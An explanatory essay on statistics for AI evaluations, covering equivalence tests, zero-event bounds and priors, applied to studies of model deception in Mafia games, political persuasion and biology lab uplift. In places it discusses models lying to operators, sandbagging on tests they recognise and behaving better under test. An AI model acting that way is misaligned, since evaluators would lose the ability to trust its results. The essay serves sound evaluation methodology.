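Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared AI players with humans. They had copies of the now-dated GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, each with ten players, two of them mafia. The human games came from an existing dataset of 44, of which they discarded 16 because players hadn't voted or had technical problems, leaving 28.

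At the end of each day in the game, a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript so far without the players' roles and named two suspects. A three-day game therefore produced three guesses. Kao and colleagues took a lower success rate to mean better deception.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games: judge named at least one mafia player | Human games: judge named at least one mafia player |
|---|---|---|
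| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All guesses | 52% of 111 | 59% of 87 |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than humans in such games and describe the result as consistent across days, although the order reverses on day 4. They report no intervals or tests. If all 198 guesses were independent, the interval for the 6.4-point difference would run from −7.5 to 20.3. But the day 3 transcript of a game contains its day 1 and day 2 transcripts, so the guesses are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. If the guesses within a game always agreed, the interval would run from about −18 to 31. On day 1 alone, where each game counts once, the difference is 15 points, with an interval from −9 to 39.

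These data are consistent with GPT-4o being a much better deceiver than the human players, about as good, or somewhat worse. To detect a true difference of 6.4 points with 80% power, researchers would need about 950 GPT-4o games and 950 human games. Adding only GPT-4o games would not be enough, because 28 human games leave a standard error of about 9 points. Even with unlimited GPT-4o games, the study could usually detect only differences of 26 points or more.

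The two sets of games also differed in ways unrelated to deception. A GPT-4o game contained about 29,500 words on average and a human game about 430. The human games had 7 to 12 players, so random guessing would name at least one mafia player in 40% of them, compared with 38% of the GPT-4o games. Measured against those baselines, the gap shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.8. Kao and colleagues argued against the idea that the long transcripts overwhelmed the judge, because it did better as transcripts grew. But the judge may still find it easier to identify mafia players from short, blunt human messages for some other reason.

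The judge's success rate also depends on which lies GPT-4 Turbo can detect, and these may differ from the lies a person would detect.

### Replays, pairing and new opponents

Running the same game again with a new random seed gives a different game, because models choose their words partly at random. It doesn't give a new opponent or a new starting position. Miller's analysis of repeated answers to the same question shows how much replaying helps. The variance of an average score is

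[V + W/K] / n,

where n is the number of different questions, K is the number of answers to each, V is the variation between questions and W is the variation between answers to the same question. Increasing K reduces only W.

For games, starting positions take the place of questions, and each position has its own roles, seating order and opponents. If the chance of winning is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across positions, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Playing each position four times instead of once then halves the variance, so 1,200 games from 300 positions are as informative as 600 games from 600 different positions.

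Replaying a position is more useful when it allows a paired comparison. Both models play the deceiver in the same positions, and the researchers analyse the difference in each position. Miller gives the standard error as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. In the example above, two equally good models that find the same positions hard have a correlation of about 1/3, so the 1,237 games per arm fall to about 825. If the positions matter less than what happens after the game starts, pairing saves less.

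The number of opponents limits precision in the same way as the number of topics in a persuasion study. If a model's advantage as a deceiver varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study with five opponent models has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many games it runs. To exclude a 5-point advantage 80% of the time when the true average is zero, the standard error must be about 2.0 points or less. The study therefore needs at least seven opponents, and more in practice, unless the researchers limit their claim to the opponents they used. Models of different sizes from one developer are probably closer to one opponent than to several.

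Later work has made these corrections easier to apply and shown how often researchers skip them. The software library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered standard errors and the number of test items needed to detect a given gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A study with standard errors that far off needs roughly three to six times as many games to reach the precision it reports.

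*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against the usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. On day 4 of the Mafia study, the judge succeeded in 7 of 9 GPT-4o games. The usual formula gives an interval from 51% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 40% to 97%.

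### When the training run is the unit

Playing more games narrows the uncertainty about one trained model. It provides little information about the training method, because training again with a different random seed produces a somewhat different model. A developer who claims that a new method does not make deception worse therefore has to train several models with both the old and new methods and treat each model as one observation.

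Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated how many runs an equivalence test needs. Their example is an earlier image-recognition study that ran two training methods twice each and compared how well the resulting models separated familiar from unfamiliar images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the averages were 0.7022 and 0.7079. The difference was inside the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed (p = 0.33), and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043.

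With two runs per method, the study had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, according to simulations based on the variation between its runs. Two runs are too few to estimate that variation well, so the observed difference had to be at least 2.9 standard errors inside the equivalence margins, compared with 1.645 in a large study. Testing each model on more images would hardly have helped, because the choice of images accounted for only about 14% of the variation.

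An 80% chance of success takes about 12 runs per method if the two methods are truly equal, and about 42 if the true difference is the 0.0056 that the study observed. Both figures rely on an estimate of the variation from four runs, which is so imprecise that the required number could be anywhere from 4 to several hundred or more. The number also varies widely between tasks. Knopov and Shvai studied 25 language models that differed only in their random seed during pretraining, and found that ruling out a one-point difference in accuracy took about 5 runs per method on one task and 636 on another.

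They recommend a pilot study to estimate the variation, but planning from its result alone is risky. In a test with 1,000 small image models, studies planned from pilots of five runs per method succeeded 60% to 66% of the time, short of the 80% target. Using a cautiously high estimate of the variation raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%.

No developer will train a frontier model twelve times to answer such a question, so a study can realistically make claims only about one finished model. For those claims, each game still counts as one observation, unless the players remember earlier games, in which case the whole tournament counts as one.

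### Deceptive acts that never occur

Researchers sometimes test for an act that should never happen, such as a model lying to its operator about what it has done. If they never see it, the usual formula is useless, because 0 events in 100 games gives a standard error of zero, as if they had proved that the model never lies.

A better question is how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the model lies in a proportion p of games, the chance of seeing no lies in n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound:

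p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model tells no lies in 100 games, the 95% upper bound on the share of games in which it lies is 2.95%. A model that lies in one game in 34 would pass this test about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 games without a lie, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. For a large number of games n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

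The epidemiologists James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in their 1983 article *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons, who may take a published complication rate of zero to mean there is no risk. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. After 100 patients and no cardiac arrests, the hospital knows that the risk is low but not that it is zero.

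The bound assumes independent trials, so the choice of unit matters even more here than for win rates. Suppose 100 games contain 3,200 statements and no lies. Counting statements gives a bound of about 0.09%. But if a model tends to follow one strategy, honest or dishonest, for a whole game, each game is only one trial and the bound is 2.95%, more than 30 times higher. Researchers who do not know which unit is closer to independent should count games.

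### How much a clean result can change a belief

Kaur turns the same calculation into a measure of evidence. Suppose a model is either risky, with a harmful output on a proportion p₁ of prompts, or acceptable, with a lower proportion p₂. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is risky by

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is risky by 0.073. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still put the chance that the model is risky at 44%.

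Kaur concludes that clean results are informative about common behaviours and that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks go too far. At a rate of 1%, the clean result is even stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. This is less striking than it sounds, because a model with that rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one would also point towards the safer model.

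"Common" refers to p₁, the rate that would worry the tester, not the rate at which the behaviour actually occurs. A clean AdvBench result is strong evidence against a 1% rate but weak evidence against a 0.1% rate, however safe the model seems. For serious deception by a system with millions of users, 0.1% might be far too high.

Comparing two models is harder than bounding the rate for one. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the largest, with 2,100, and was 22.6% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the percentages reflect only the suites' sizes and don't show which suite is better. The suites test different things, including excessive refusals and knowledge about safety,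 and none measures deception.

Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and estimates that with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. The loss can be much worse for rare behaviour. Suppose a model always lies in one kind of scenario, which makes up 1% of all scenarios, and never lies in any other. Researchers who play one game in each of 300 randomly chosen scenarios have about a 5% chance of missing this. If they play ten games in each of 30 scenarios, the chance is 74%.

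When a tester adapts each message to the model's last reply, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it has a hundred messages, but that trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign catches a deceptive model 90% of the time and wrongly flags an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is deceptive nine-fold. If it wrongly flags acceptable models 85% of the time, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third. To estimate the detection rate, testers need a positive control, a model that they know can deceive, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports how often its tests catch such a model. The estimate would be too high for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

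Kaur also assumes a fixed scoring rule, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which that rule flags outputs. This is a reasonable simplification for harmful instructions, which a judge can usually recognise from the text, but a serious limitation for deception, because a judge is most likely to miss the lies that work best. If the judge catches half of all lies, 299 games with no flagged lies only show that the model lies in fewer than about 2% of games.

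Researchers can measure how often the judge misses lies by giving it transcripts in which they know who lied, but that estimate is uncertain. If the judge catches 15 lies out of 30, its true detection rate could be as low as about a third. In that case, the 299 games in which the judge found no lies could still have come from a model that lies in 3% of games.

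## Testing the result against the smallest effect of concern

A one-sided equivalence test takes four steps, shown here for the invented study with 100 people per arm:

1. Write down the limit. The researchers fixed it at 3 points before they collected any data.
2. Calculate the estimate and its standard error. The AI came out 2 points ahead of the text, with a standard error of 2.83 points.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. The result, 2 + 1.645 × 2.83 ≈ 6.7 points, is the one-sided 95% upper bound.
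4. Compare the bound with the limit. A bound below 3 would support the claim that the AI's advantage is smaller than 3 points. This one is 6.7, so the study does not support the claim.

If the researchers repeated the study many times, the upper bound would fall below the true advantage only 5% of the time. The estimate of 2 points is 0.35 standard errors below the 3-point limit, so an AI with a true 3-point advantage would produce an estimate that low or lower about 36% of the time. That figure is the test's p-value, and it would need to be below 5% for the researchers to rule out an advantage of 3 points or more.

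To pass the test with 100 people per arm, the AI would have had to score at least 1.7 points worse than the text. With 934 per arm, it would pass if its estimated advantage over the text were below about 1.5 points.

### Testing both directions

A claim that two persuaders are equivalent needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described for drug studies in 1987 and Lakens explained to psychologists in a 2017 primer. With a margin of M on each side, the researchers calculate two statistics:

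t_L = (estimate + M) / standard error

t_U = (estimate − M) / standard error.

In a large study, researchers can claim equivalence if t_L is above 1.645 and t_U is below −1.645. In the invented study, t_L is 5 / 2.83 = 1.77 (p = 0.04), so the data rule out the AI being at least 3 points worse than the text. But t_U is −0.35 (p = 0.36), so the data do not rule out the AI being at least 3 points better. Both tests have to pass, so researchers usually report only the larger p-value.

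The procedure passes if and only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. Here it runs from −2.7 to 6.7 points, and its upper end is the one-sided bound from step 3. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, points out that readers need both the 95% interval for an ordinary test against zero and the 90% interval for equivalence.

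The choice of confidence interval can decide whether a test shows equivalence. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated the audio adjustments of a small model and of GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.115 points with a standard error of 0.069, and the equivalence margin was 0.25. The upper end of the 90% interval is 0.229, so the test showed equivalence. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.2502, so a test with a 2.5% error rate on each side would not have shown it. Researchers should therefore set both the error rate and the margin beforehand.

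A study can be too small to pass, whatever its data. *Classification testing* (2026) notes that the procedure can succeed only if the standard error is smaller than the margin divided by 1.645. For a 3-point margin and the invented ratings, that requires more than 240 people per arm. With 100 per arm, the 90% interval is 9.3 points wide, so it can't fit between −3 and 3. Even with 250 per arm, two truly equal persuaders would pass only about 3% of the time.

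The procedure is also stricter than its stated error rate implies when the study is small. At 250 per arm, a true difference of exactly 3 points would pass 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. The same work proposes a test that raises this rate to 5%, as a simpler alternative to an earlier test by Berger and Hsu. But with 100 people per arm, the AI and the text would count as equivalent under the new test whenever they came out within 0.3 points of each other, even though the 90% interval would extend to nearly 5 points either side. Many readers would reasonably reject that conclusion. The one-sided test needs no such correction, because its error rate at the limit is already 5%.

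### Four results and what to write

Researchers who test against both zero and the limit can get four results. The table assumes a 3-point limit and a standard deviation of 20.

| Significant advantage? | 3 points excluded? | Example | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 per arm, estimate 2.0, 95% interval −3.5 to 7.5, upper bound 6.7 | "We could not tell whether the AI has an advantage, and an advantage of 3 points or more remains possible." |
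| No | Yes | 934 per arm, estimate 0.5, 95% interval −1.3 to 2.3, upper bound 2.0 | "If the AI has any advantage over the text, it is smaller than 3 points." |
| Yes | Yes | 3,200 per arm, estimate 1.2, 95% interval 0.2 to 2.2, upper bound 2.0 | "The AI is more persuasive than the text, but by less than 3 points." |
| Yes | No | 934 per arm, estimate 3.5, 95% interval 1.7 to 5.3, upper bound 5.0 | "The AI is more persuasive than the text, and an advantage of 3 points or more remains possible." |

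The top two rows would both appear in an abstract as "no significant difference", although only the second supports a rule-out claim.

People often find the third row odd because the result is both statistically significant and reassuring. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes and want to check that this doesn't affect their mood. The tired group's mood is 0.32 points lower, and the margin is 0.5 points. With 15 people per group, the data exclude neither zero nor a half-point drop. With 200 per group and the same averages, they exclude both (p = 0.003 against zero, p = 0.048 against the margin), so mood fell, but by less than the researchers had decided mattered. In a persuasion study with a 3-point limit, this result requires at least about 1,160 people per arm, because a smaller study can't separate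 an estimate from both zero and 3.

In the fourth row, the researchers have not shown that the AI's advantage exceeds 3 points. Showing that would take a minimum-effect test, which swaps the null and alternative hypotheses and requires the lower end of the interval to be above 3 points. An AI can therefore fail a rule-out test without anyone having shown that it is dangerous. The decision that follows depends on who carries the burden of proof.

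### When nobody fixed a limit

Researchers who set no limit can report an exclusion bound, the smallest margin that their data would have rejected. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how the scores of research proposals change when a newer version of a model replaces the old one as reviewer. In one test, giving both versions the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The result was nonsignificant, and Zhang and Yang reported that the data exclude changes of 0.143 standard deviations or more.

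They do not claim equivalence, because they had not decided beforehand that a change of 0.143 was too small to matter. Where a bound is too wide to be useful, they say readers should treat the result as inconclusive. One of their tests, which covered 33 proposals, could exclude only effects above 0.427 standard deviations. They also warn that each bound applies only to the conditions they tested and that effects too small to detect could add up over repeated rounds.

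A very tight bound can mislead too. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher "yes, something changed" score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing. The models scored 0.5007. Ferrara chose no margin and instead reported the tightest one the data supported, using

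bound = (estimate − 0.5) + 1.645 × standard error,

which came to less than 0.15 percentage points.

That figure comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the eight models. It also implies a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, which is possible only if the answers to the altered and unaltered runs rarely differed. By a rough calculation, they differed in about 1% of pairs. One of the two models gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The bound applies to the yes-or-no answer and does not rule out a real signal in the confidence rating. A persuasion study could have the same problem if nearly everyone gave the same answer to a blunt question such as "Have you changed your mind?"

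Ferrara did show that the method could detect the ability when present, by training a model that reported such changes almost perfectly. A check like this makes an exclusion bound much more convincing.

Statisticians disagree about how much one can conclude from an exclusion bound. Campbell and Gustafson object that the data are certain to reject the bound because the researchers chose a bound that the data reject. Ng objects that an identical repeat of the study would reject the same bound only half the time. In the invented study, a repeat would exclude 6.7 points only if its estimate were 2 or lower, which would happen half the time if the true advantage is 2.

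Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, reply that the upper bound should be judged by how useful it is for decisions. If harm grows steadily with the size of the effect, someone who knows the upper bound on the effect can put a 95% upper bound on the harm from whatever they decide to do. A pass or fail against a single limit is less useful to them, unless harm jumps at exactly that limit. This argument suits persuasion, where harm does not jump at 3 points. Someone still has to judge how much harm is tolerable, because the bound does not settle that. A regulator who had set a limit independently could compare it with the bound.

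Researchers must still fix the error rate in advance, because a developer who picked the confidence level after seeing the data could get the bound below almost any limit. In the invented study, the upper bound is 6.7 points at 95% confidence, 4.4 at 80% and 3.0 at 64%. Koobs and Koning offer a way to choose the level afterwards and keep the error guarantee. It uses e-values, a measure of evidence that on average does not exceed 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The resulting bound is wider. A simple version, tuned for a 5% error rate, gives 8.9 points instead of 6.7.

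### An equivalence claim from three runs

Even a correct formula gives a meaningless result if researchers count the wrong things. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether telling models to reason at greater length improves their accuracy on puzzles that require tracking a long series of moves. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across twelve models. Based on two one-sided tests, the paper describes this as consistent with equivalence within 5 points.

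Each of those tests used three runs per condition. Guo and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from their choice of words, so the runs differed only because of small numerical variations in the computers. Agreement between three such runs shows that the computation is repeatable, but it provides almost no information about how the two prompts would compare on other puzzles.

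Guo and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call the equivalence claim "suggestive". The conclusion may well be right, since each condition covered up to 5,000 puzzles. A proper test would have required comparing the two prompts puzzle by puzzle, but they had not kept records that linked each puzzle's results across conditions. Researchers would make the same mistake if they had an AI judge score the same persuasion transcripts three times and treated the three totals as their sample.

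An equivalence result can change when the analysis counts the right units. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad advice. One experiment tested whether editing a model's weights reduced the misbehaviour more than it reduced the model's ability to play a bad character on request. Across 195 test items, the interval for the difference lay inside an equivalence band that Nadaf had fixed beforehand. But the items came from 75 prompts, and when Nadaf used prompts as the unit of analysis, the interval extended outside the band. Nadaf reported both results and concluded that the experiment had only failed to find a difference.

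### Power calculated from the observed effect

When a study finds nothing significant, researchers sometimes calculate its power afterwards, treating the observed effect as the true one. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey showed in 2001 that this "observed power" adds nothing, because it is just the p-value in another form. For an ordinary two-sided test, p = 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and every nonsignificant result has less than that. In the invented study, where p is 0.48, observed power is 11%.

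Using observed power to judge a null result also favors the weaker evidence. Suppose two studies with 100 people per arm find nonsignificant advantages of 2 and 5 points, with observed power of 11% and 42%. Someone who trusts a nonsignificant result more when power is high would take the 5-point study as the better evidence that the AI has no advantage, even though its upper bound is 9.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the other.

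Calculating power after a study is reasonable if the effect size used comes from outside the study's data. For example, it is useful to know that a study had a 19% chance of detecting a 3-point advantage, whatever its result was.

### Changing the limit after seeing the data

Raising the limit even modestly after the data arrive can greatly increase the chance that an AI passes when it should not. Suppose a study with 934 people per arm has a 3-point limit, and the developer privately plans to switch to 4 points if the AI fails. An AI with a true advantage of 3 points should pass 5% of the time, but with the fallback it passes 29%.

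A developer who is unsure of the right limit can name several, each with its own consequence. For example, the developer might release the AI normally if the upper bound is below 2 points, restrict political uses if it is between 2 and 4, and withhold the AI if it is above 4. Testing several limits this way needs no statistical correction, because the developer compares the same upper bound with each one. The developer does need to publish the whole list before the data arrive.

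### Many prompts and many versions

Developers usually test more than one prompt or model. Researchers looking for any effect among many comparisons usually make each test stricter, because twenty tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm more often than not. When Zhang and Yang corrected for 11 results, one that had been just significant (p ≈ 0.045) no longer was.

A rule-out claim about a set of prompts doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons, provided that every prompt has to pass its own test. Suppose the claim is that none of ten prompts gives the AI an advantage of 3 points or more, and each prompt is tested at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one prompt gives an advantage that large, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all ten pass can't be higher than that. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and the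 two one-sided tests procedure is an example of one.

Requiring an AI to pass every test makes a harmless AI more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the developer needs about 1,390 people per arm for each comparison, up from 760.

Requiring only one version of a model to pass raises the false clearance rate. If ten versions all have a true 3-point advantage and each gets its own study, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. That is the false clearance rate for a developer who releases the passing version and reports its result, even though the rate for each test alone is much lower. The developer has to either correct for ten attempts or test the chosen version again on new people.

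Choosing a prompt from a screening round also biases the estimate of its effect. Suppose researchers try ten equally persuasive prompts on 100 people each, with a standard deviation of 20. By chance alone, the top prompt would score about 3.1 points above its true value on average. If the researchers calculated the upper bound from those same responses, a harmless AI would probably fail the test. Picking the prompt that looked weakest has the opposite effect, and an AI with a 3-point advantage could appear to have none. Testing the chosen prompt on a fresh sample removes the bias in both cases, because the new responses didn't affect the choice.

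However, testing on a fresh sample can't correct a poor choice of prompt. If one of the ten prompts is truly 3 points stronger than the rest, it would rank first in that screening round only about half the time. Researchers can screen more people, or take the best three or four prompts forward and require all of them to pass.

In an exploratory analysis by Zhang and Yang, a short note about each proposal's flaws seemed to change the gap between old and new reviewers by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37). They then fixed the direction, scale and test in advance and repeated the comparison on another pair of models, where the estimate was −0.08. They call this replication null, but its interval, −0.49 to 0.33, includes the original estimate. With 33 proposals, the replication was too small to settle whether the first finding was real.

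### The probability that the effect is too large

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the AI's advantage exceeds the limit, which many decision-makers want to know and a p-value does not provide. The researchers start with a prior, a distribution describing what they believed about the advantage before the study, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The share of the posterior above 3 points is the probability that the advantage is larger than 3 points. A team might clear an AI if that probability is under 5%.

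The answer depends on the prior, especially in small studies. The table compares three priors for the two invented studies with a 3-point limit. A flat prior treats all advantages as equally plausible. The sceptical and experienced priors are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, centred on 0 and 3 points respectively.

| Prior | Chance the advantage exceeds 3 points, before the study | After 100 per arm, estimate 2.0 | After 934 per arm, estimate 1.7 |
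|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | not defined | 36% | 8% |
| Sceptical (centred on 0) | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Experienced (centred on 3) | 50% | 43% | 12% |

A sceptical prior is cautious in medicine, where it makes a new drug harder to approve, but lenient for an AI risk, where doubting that the AI has an effect amounts to assuming that it is safe. With this prior, the AI passes the test after the 100-person study because the probability of a dangerous advantage is 2.7%. The data had raised that probability from 2.3%, so the AI passed entirely because of the prior.

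A prior centred on 3 is easy to defend because GPT-4o's advantage over text was roughly that size in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Under this prior, neither study clears the AI. The three answers are closer together in the larger study but still differ on whether to clear the AI. A team using this method should publish the prior before collecting data, show the results under a less favourable one, and state how high the probability would have to be to stop a release.

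The Bayesian approach lets researchers combine evidence from earlier models, and it gives a probability that people can weigh against the harm of being wrong. But a 5% posterior probability does not guarantee that the method clears dangerous models only 5% of the time, because the actual rate depends on how well the prior matches reality.

### A laboratory trial with a null result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a different dangerous capability, helping beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus, but all of these questions apply to its result. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and assessors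 did not know who had used the models.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the group with models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is nonsignificant, and the data are consistent with the models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If the smallest effect of concern were a doubling, this result would belong in the top row of the table of four outcomes.

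The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which a trial with 75 people per arm would distinguish 90% of the time. After the trial, they used the internet group's actual success rate to calculate that its power was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. This calculation is legitimate after the fact because they specified those effects themselves and did not use the observed one.

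Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which used far more of the data than an analysis based on the nine people who finished the core sequence. They estimated that access to the AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval only by coincidence. They describe the analysis as post hoc and say that other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The result also depends on the priors and on assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

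The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" beginners' completion of complex procedures. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how large an increase counts as substantial, and the trial set no threshold. If the posterior is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that closely reproduces the reported 85.5%, there is about a 13% chance that the typical uplift is more than twofold and about a 41% chance that it is more than 1.5-fold. Hong and colleagues' 2.6-fold figure is an exclusion bound, so it addresses concern about a tripling but not about a doubling.

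Their discussion also says that access "did improve" performance in growing cells, which is a firmer claim than the results justify. In that task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The difference became significant (p = 0.025) when they counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but this is one significant result among several tasks and two ways of counting people. The group with models also finished the task faster and in fewer attempts, which is consistent with a benefit.

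If the models had no effect and 6.6% of people in each group succeeded, ruling out a doubling in the main outcome with 80% power would take about 370 people per arm. If the true uplift were about 1.4-fold, ruling out a doubling would take about 1,200 per arm, roughly sixteen times as many as the trial had.

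## What a bound from one study leaves open

A one-sided 95% bound accounts only for chance in who took part and which arm they were assigned to. In the invented study with 934 people per arm, an estimated advantage of 0.5 points over the text gave a bound of 2.0, so the AI passed against a limit of 3. But the effect may exceed 2.0 points if someone prompts the AI better, picks another subject or audience, or lets the conversations run longer, and recruiting more people would not have solved this problem. Researchers have measured how much some of these changes matter.

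### Prompting and training

In their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, its post-training (training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text) and its instructions.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 | p < 0.001 |
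| Sending the most promising of 12 or more draft replies, open-weight models | 2.32 | p < 0.001 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 | p = 0.003 |
| Extra training on successful persuasive conversations, open-weight models | 0.26 | p = 0.23 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each draft reply would shift the other person's views, then used its predictions to choose among the drafts. The method doesn't require access to the persuading model's weights. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 GPT-4o.

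Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-term gains in persuasiveness will come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. Their fitted line predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power, which is less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size. Among commercial models alone, a tenfold increase went with a gain of 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85 that includes both zero and the 1.59 found across all models.

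A better prompt can raise an AI's advantage above a limit that it passed in a study. Suppose the researchers in the invented study only told the AI to be persuasive, and its true advantage over the text was 1 point. The AI would pass against the 3-point limit about 70% of the time with 934 people per arm, and about 99% of the time with 3,200 per arm. If a user then tells the AI to use facts and evidence, and this adds 2.29 points, its advantage rises to about 3.3 points. The larger study makes the researchers more confident that the AI is under the limit, but only with the prompt they tested. In the study that produced the bound of 2.0, adding the prompt's gain and its uncertainty raises the bound to about 4.4, so the AI fails.

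Averaging over several prompts or models has a similar weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues used part of their data to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training, and the rest to measure the effect of those combinations. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who disagreed with the AI's position at the start, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2.

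Testers can't assume that the best prompt from an earlier study will also be best in theirs. In Anthropic's 2024 study, the most persuasive prompt overall let the model invent facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt (p = 0.157). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −1.7 to 0.3, so the data rule out more than a tiny gain from fabrication for that model. The facts-and-evidence prompt was itself the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign petitions.

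The format of the test matters as well. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages by 24 models on 25,982 people and found sharply diminishing returns to size, with the leading models barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large. Its conclusion was limited to static messages, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 points further than a message it had written. Even a test that uses conversations can miss an ability because of how the software is set up. In the 2026 trial against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting the AI to short, slow messages cut its effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), although the conversations had about as many turns.

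A low score can also mean that the model held back. It could refuse because of its safety training, or it could underperform deliberately (sandbagging) if it recognises a test and a low score would serve a goal it acquired in training. The confidence interval accounts for neither possibility. One check is to train the model further on the task, which should sharply improve a model that was holding back. In the 2025 experiments, such training added only 0.26 points for the open-weight models, with an upper limit of about 0.7 implied by the p-value. But choosing among draft replies added 2.32 points for the same models, so one method's failure to find hidden ability does not show that there is none.

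### Other subjects and other places

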